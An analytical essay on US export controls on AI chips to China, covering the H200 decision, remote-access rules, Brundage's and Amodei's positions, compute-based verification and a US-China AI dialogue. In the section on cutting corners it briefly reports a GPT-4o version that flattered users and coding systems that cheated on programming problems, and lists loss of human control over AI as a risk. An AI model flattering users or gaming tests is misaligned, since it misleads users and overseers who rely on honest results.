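On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported. The permission did not cover Blackwell or the coming Rubin generation. According to a source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump had concluded that the risk was low because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. But a company can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them in one system, so comparable systems do not mean Huawei could supply as much compute as Nvidia.

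Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". After a formal rule cleared the sales, Matt Pottinger, an Asia adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress the administration was on the wrong track, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

A later Brookings commentary defended the looser policy, arguing that the critics' fears made sense only if superintelligence was near, that AI progress had levelled off, and that strict controls would needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Events in 2026 refuted the claim that progress had levelled off. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as central to the debate over controls. The argument about the Chinese market can hold even if AI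 keeps improving, but only if China buys American chips.

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had backed selling H200s to China as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). By mid-May 2026, Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China.

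Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens Huang's case, since Washington cannot make China dependent on chips that China won't take. It also complicates Brundage's case, because he agreed when Schneider suggested that the controls could be useless only if nobody in China wanted the chips. But the decision was Beijing's, and a government may accept slower AI labs for some years to build up its own chipmakers. Chinese labs kept using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

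Brundage is not known to have commented on the H20 or H200 decisions. Kahn mentioned him in an article on the H20 ban, but only for the general view that making training harder for China probably makes sense.

### Chips outside China

In January 2025, Villasenor named remote computing as a weakness of the controls, because a company can use a chip without possessing it. The US government took almost two years to act on this.

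BIS dealt with foreign subsidiaries first, confirming on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months before that. Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

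Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt, subject to reporting.

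The rule has not ended the argument over enforcement. Four days later, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit. Rhodium thought the most likely course lay between deal-making with China and strict enforcement.

The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI labs, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. This is stronger evidence for Brundage's view than Liang's remark because it estimates the size of the effect. However, the forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. Moonshot would also benefit if Washington decided the rule was too harsh.

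### The gap between Chinese and American models

In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese, and they trailed the best American models by some months. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Moonshot released it in October, before the rule on remote access. The real gap may be larger than the gap between public models, since leading American labs keep some of their best work private, as Heim and Huang noted.

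The gap between Chinese and American models shows that the controls have not stopped China. It doesn't show whether they slowed it, because nobody knows how China would have done without them. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind. If they would have been three months behind with free access to chips, the controls added four months to the American lead. If they would have been ten months behind, because their engineers would have had less reason to economise, the controls shortened it by three months.

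A change in the gap would also be hard to interpret, because American labs have bought far more compute since 2025, Chinese labs have learned from American models, and Washington has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Comparing releases from Moonshot and similar labs before and after the November rule will give better evidence. Even then, a slowdown at Moonshot would show only that losing chips hurts a lab that had come to rely on them, not what Chinese labs would have built if they had been free to buy chips since 2022.

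## How can one support the controls and oppose a reckless race?

In his essay on R1, Brundage wrote that building AI that matches and then exceeds human abilities takes both scale and skill. Scale means millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing power and data, and skill means dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. This explains both his support for the controls and his opposition to a reckless race. Withholding chips slows China because scale matters, but it cannot give the United States a monopoly, because China already has the skill and there is no secret ingredient that the United States could guard forever.

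DeepSeek had built R1 with at most tens of thousands of high-end GPUs, and Brundage expected it to get more, with a growing share made in China. He thought China was too far along in chipmaking, and too committed to AI, for the United States to stop it entirely without a war that would ruin both countries. The United States might keep the best models and serve more users. But even in second place, China would have very powerful military and economic capabilities, so the United States had to both compete and coexist with it.

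Many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Brundage accepted the comparison but argued that Sputnik showed a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall. The United States, China and India all reached orbit too, and while they competed in space they also had to avoid hitting one another's satellites.

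The comparison works well for the claim that others will follow, but less well for coexistence, because a stolen model or a secret training run is much harder to detect than a satellite, which countries can watch from the ground.

### Amodei's different hope

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the same controls in the same week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and take millions of chips to build. If China could get that many, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. If not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. He thought this lead might last, because AI can help to build better AI. He called well-enforced controls the "most important determinant" of which world would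 come about.

Amodei and Brundage disagreed less than this suggests. Amodei wanted to deny China military dominance but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and he was unsure that a unipolar world would last. Brundage accepted that automated engineers might one day put American models dramatically ahead, but he did not want Washington to plan on it. In April, Brundage and Werner named Amodei as an advocate of the unipolar scenario and called it "contrary to the nature of AI technology".

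Much depends on whether a small lead compounds, which Rhodium Group still treated as an open question in December 2026. If models that build their own successors give the frontrunner a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could be enough for Amodei's scenario. If the effects come gradually, China will have similar capabilities soon afterwards. Theft could also end a lead. Brundage wrote in September 2025 that AI companies were far from ready to stop skilled state hackers, and that a country with a stolen model would be limited mainly by the chips available to adapt and run it.

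By late 2026 Amodei had moved towards Brundage's combination of policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models and for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the international step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei still wanted to preserve the American lead, as did his company, Anthropic, which called the controls "incredibly successful" in a post describing two scenarios for 2028.

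Rhodium describes the reasoning that links the two policies. If advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. On this view, the controls slow China and so give American companies time to be cautious. That works only if the companies use the time to improve safety, and competition with one another gives them a reason not to.

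### A stronger BIS and finer controls

Brundage told Schneider that Washington had options between letting Nvidia sell whatever it liked and cutting China off completely. He wanted finer controls that would allow civilian uses while keeping some technology from China's military. This would take detailed agreements, enough staff at the Commerce Department to carry them out, and new technical tools, possibly including trackers on chips. Without them, Brundage said, the government was stuck in an "all-or-nothing paradigm". Commerce could barely revise its rules in time for Nvidia's latest chips.

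In the essay, he asked for political backing for BIS as well as money, and suggested that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, could provide technical help.

Faster updates depend mostly on staff and political will, and they matter because gaps can stay open for a long time, as when BIS took a year to close the H800 gap. Finer controls are much harder because the same chip can run a hospital's software or a weapons programme, and a buyer can change its use after delivery. Brundage doubted in September 2025 that outside observers could tell civilian from military computing by external signs alone. He saw some hope in combining special hardware with checks on the software, but engineers still had to develop the methods.

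rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a way to encourage that work. BIS would announce which security properties a chip needs to qualify for looser restrictions, and American companies would then have a commercial reason to develop them.

### The proposed deal with Beijing

In April 2025 Brundage and Werner argued that if the controls only delayed the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI, Washington should use the time to reach an agreement before Beijing mobilised its whole industrial base for AI. They warned that a Chinese government that thought its survival was at stake could build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors, much faster than the United States could.

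Brundage and Werner cited the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons and over sales of nuclear power to developing countries, yet signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. They thought Trump was a plausible dealmaker because he cared more about shared interests than shared values. He had also spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control of it.

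They wanted the two countries to agree on guardrails against catastrophic harm and to let each other check compliance, probably by tracking the use of compute. Their model was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. They also suggested that Washington could act alone by paying to fix security flaws in open-source software, which people in every country use.

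In return, Beijing would get reassurance that the United States did not mean to undermine Communist Party rule. In September, Brundage added the idea of offering Beijing chips, which he and Werner had not proposed.

### Cutting corners

In his chapter for RAND, Brundage explains that he thought competition without an agreement was so dangerous because safety work takes time, and a company or country that takes the time may fall behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, companies were giving outside testers a few days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

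Brundage accepted that better safety procedures might explain some of the speed-up, but he argued that if they did, companies would be fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely sold coding systems cheated on programming problems.

He feared that the same habits would spread to national security, where they could contribute to several kinds of crisis:

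- a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene
- a preemptive attack on a country that seems close to a decisive advantage
- a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack
- the loss of human control over an advanced AI system.

Almost all of Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting concerns Western companies competing with one another. This evidence supports domestic safety rules at least as well as it supports a deal with China, and export controls do nothing to ease competition between those companies. For governments, he relied on the argument that caution becomes too great a disadvantage when others move faster. That is plausible, but he gave no example of a government lowering its AI safety standards because of a foreign rival.

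### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagreed with Brundage about speed. In her chapter of the same collection, she argued that the greatest danger is a long period when everyone expects artificial general intelligence but nobody knows how close the others are. She drew on Robert Jervis's account of the "security dilemma", in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, especially when they cannot tell defence from attack. Similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba in the early nuclear age. Kreps thought that a faster race would shorten the dangerous period, and that the resulting AI could help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

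Kreps's argument assumes a fairly open race, in which governments and companies can see how well rival models perform and how much compute went into them. But the collection's editors pointed out that competitive pressure may make openness less likely. The evidence so far favours Brundage on this, since leading labs have become more secretive. Kreps conceded that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stayed secretive.

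The two also had very different timelines. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so racing could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so racing would now remove little of the uncertainty that worried Kreps.

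But Kreps and Brundage both wanted to track compute. Tracking would reduce the uncertainty without speeding up the race if it showed each side what the other was doing. Brundage thought better enforcement of export controls would make it clearer who had how much compute, but the controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips.

### Using chips to check an agreement

Brundage thought inspectors could use compute to check compliance with an agreement because only a few companies are involved in supplying most advanced chips. They include Nvidia, TSMC, the chipmaker Samsung, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential machines for chip factories. Outsiders can also see the buildings and power supplies that large data centres need. He imagined an inspection system partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

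Inspectors would need to know more than where the chips are, because a company may control chips in another country's data centre, and a count of chips does not show what they are doing. But each chip can perform only so many operations a second, so inspectors could ask operators to account for most of their chips' capacity. Brundage calls the unaccounted-for capacity "dark compute" and suggests reducing it to an acceptable level.

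Suppose a country declares a million chips, each about as good as an H800, and inspectors confirm what 95% of that capacity was used for in a given month. The rest is equivalent to 50,000 chips running for a month, or 36.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, so this dark compute would be enough for thirteen training runs of that size every month. With another 100,000 undeclared chips, the country would have enough for 39. The acceptable level of dark compute therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes, and efficiency gains keep lowering that amount.

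### Chips as a reward, and the summons of Nvidia

In September, Brundage proposed a reward for keeping to safety standards, which could be next-generation chips, chip design tools or large-scale cloud computing. If a violation was confirmed or a country left the inspection system, suppliers could stop exports or switch off the hardware remotely. He wanted a range of penalties with clear triggers, along with rewards such as early access to AI products.

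This gives China a better reason to cooperate than a flat ban does, because under a ban it gets no more chips no matter how carefully it behaves. But the buyer has to accept hardware that someone else can disable, and Beijing objected to that idea two months before the chapter appeared.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track H20 chips and shut them down remotely. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that this happened about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors". According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who described Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature, and it also mentioned calls by US lawmakers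 for tracking features on exported chips.

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes possible requirements, such as regular location checks through a server, and raises the question of whether the measures would preserve global trust in American technology. The bill was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*.

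Beijing may have had commercial reasons for the summons, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Brundage was also proposing an open mechanism under an agreement, not a secret backdoor. Even so, the summons suggests that it would be very hard to persuade China to accept an American off-switch. Brundage said the design would need great care to protect privacy and security, but he did not settle who would control the switch or who would decide whether a violation had occurred.

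Such a switch would also be one-sided, because China has no similar hold over American data centres. Its nearest equivalent is its supply of rare earths. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) wrote that Chinese export controls on these materials had already frightened Washington into a technology détente.

Conditional cloud access might be easier to arrange. A cloud company can suspend a customer without any switch in the chip, and Washington could attach conditions to the licences that BIS has required since November 2026 for data centres serving Chinese companies. But Chinese companies would still depend on American permission, which Beijing wants to avoid.

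### China's own chips

Brundage conceded that a separate Chinese supply chain could weaken both uses of chips. Inspection methods developed for one set of technologies might not work on the other, and countries that depended less on each other would have less reason to negotiate. He thought tracking could still work as long as advanced chip factories remained so expensive that they were hard to hide. But outsiders who can see a factory may not know how many working chips it produces, and undeclared chips tripled the dark compute in the example.

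China's supply is growing. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimated that China's several hundred older-generation lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, could almost certainly make millions of high-end dies in 2026. Rhodium estimated how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms under two policies:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
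|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every case, but by 2030 the size of that lead depends heavily on Chinese chip production. For the same American total, a US lead of 5 to 1 instead of 17 to 1 means that China has more than three times as much compute. The more chips China makes at home, the less an export ban would hurt it, and the less Washington can demand in return for American chips.

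The controls may also speed up this loss of leverage. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter rules would push China towards self-reliance sooner. If he was right, withholding chips now makes a later offer of conditional access less attractive. That is a reason to make the offer early, although Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests it may already prefer independence.

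### Slowing China while reassuring it

Brundage and Werner wanted Washington to reassure Beijing about the survival of Communist Party rule while competing to stay ahead in AI. The two goals are compatible in principle, because a government can resent being second without fearing for its existence. But Beijing has to judge American intentions partly by the controls.

The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses. Schneider told Brundage this description seemed somewhat disingenuous. Brundage agreed, because he also saw economic reasons for slowing Chinese AI. A Chinese official who read the interview could reasonably conclude that the controls were aimed at China's development as well as its army.

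The suspicion could extend to safety proposals. The Cairo Review traces the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint to people working on AI safety, and cites a 2018 report by Brundage and others as an influential early example. If the same people propose using chips both to slow China and to inspect it, Beijing may see the inspections as an extension of the effort to slow it.

Brundage's modest aim makes it easier for him to support the controls while opposing a reckless race. He warned that a state might attack first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The lasting American lead that Amodei hoped for in January 2025 is much more likely to provoke that fear than a lead of some months over a China that also has powerful AI. More finely targeted controls would also help, because Washington could point to the civilian uses it allowed.

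Talks have since begun, and the controls remain in place. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

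This resembles the hotlines and talks that Brundage and Werner recommended, and it shows that export controls do not rule them out. But Xinhua's list of outcomes includes no safety standards or inspections. The agreement also came after Washington loosened its rules on chip sales, so it is weak evidence that Beijing will cooperate under strict controls.

The November rule on remote access is a harder test. BIS issued it days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from enforcing the controls fully. If Rhodium is right, American officials do see a trade-off between slowing China and keeping relations calm.
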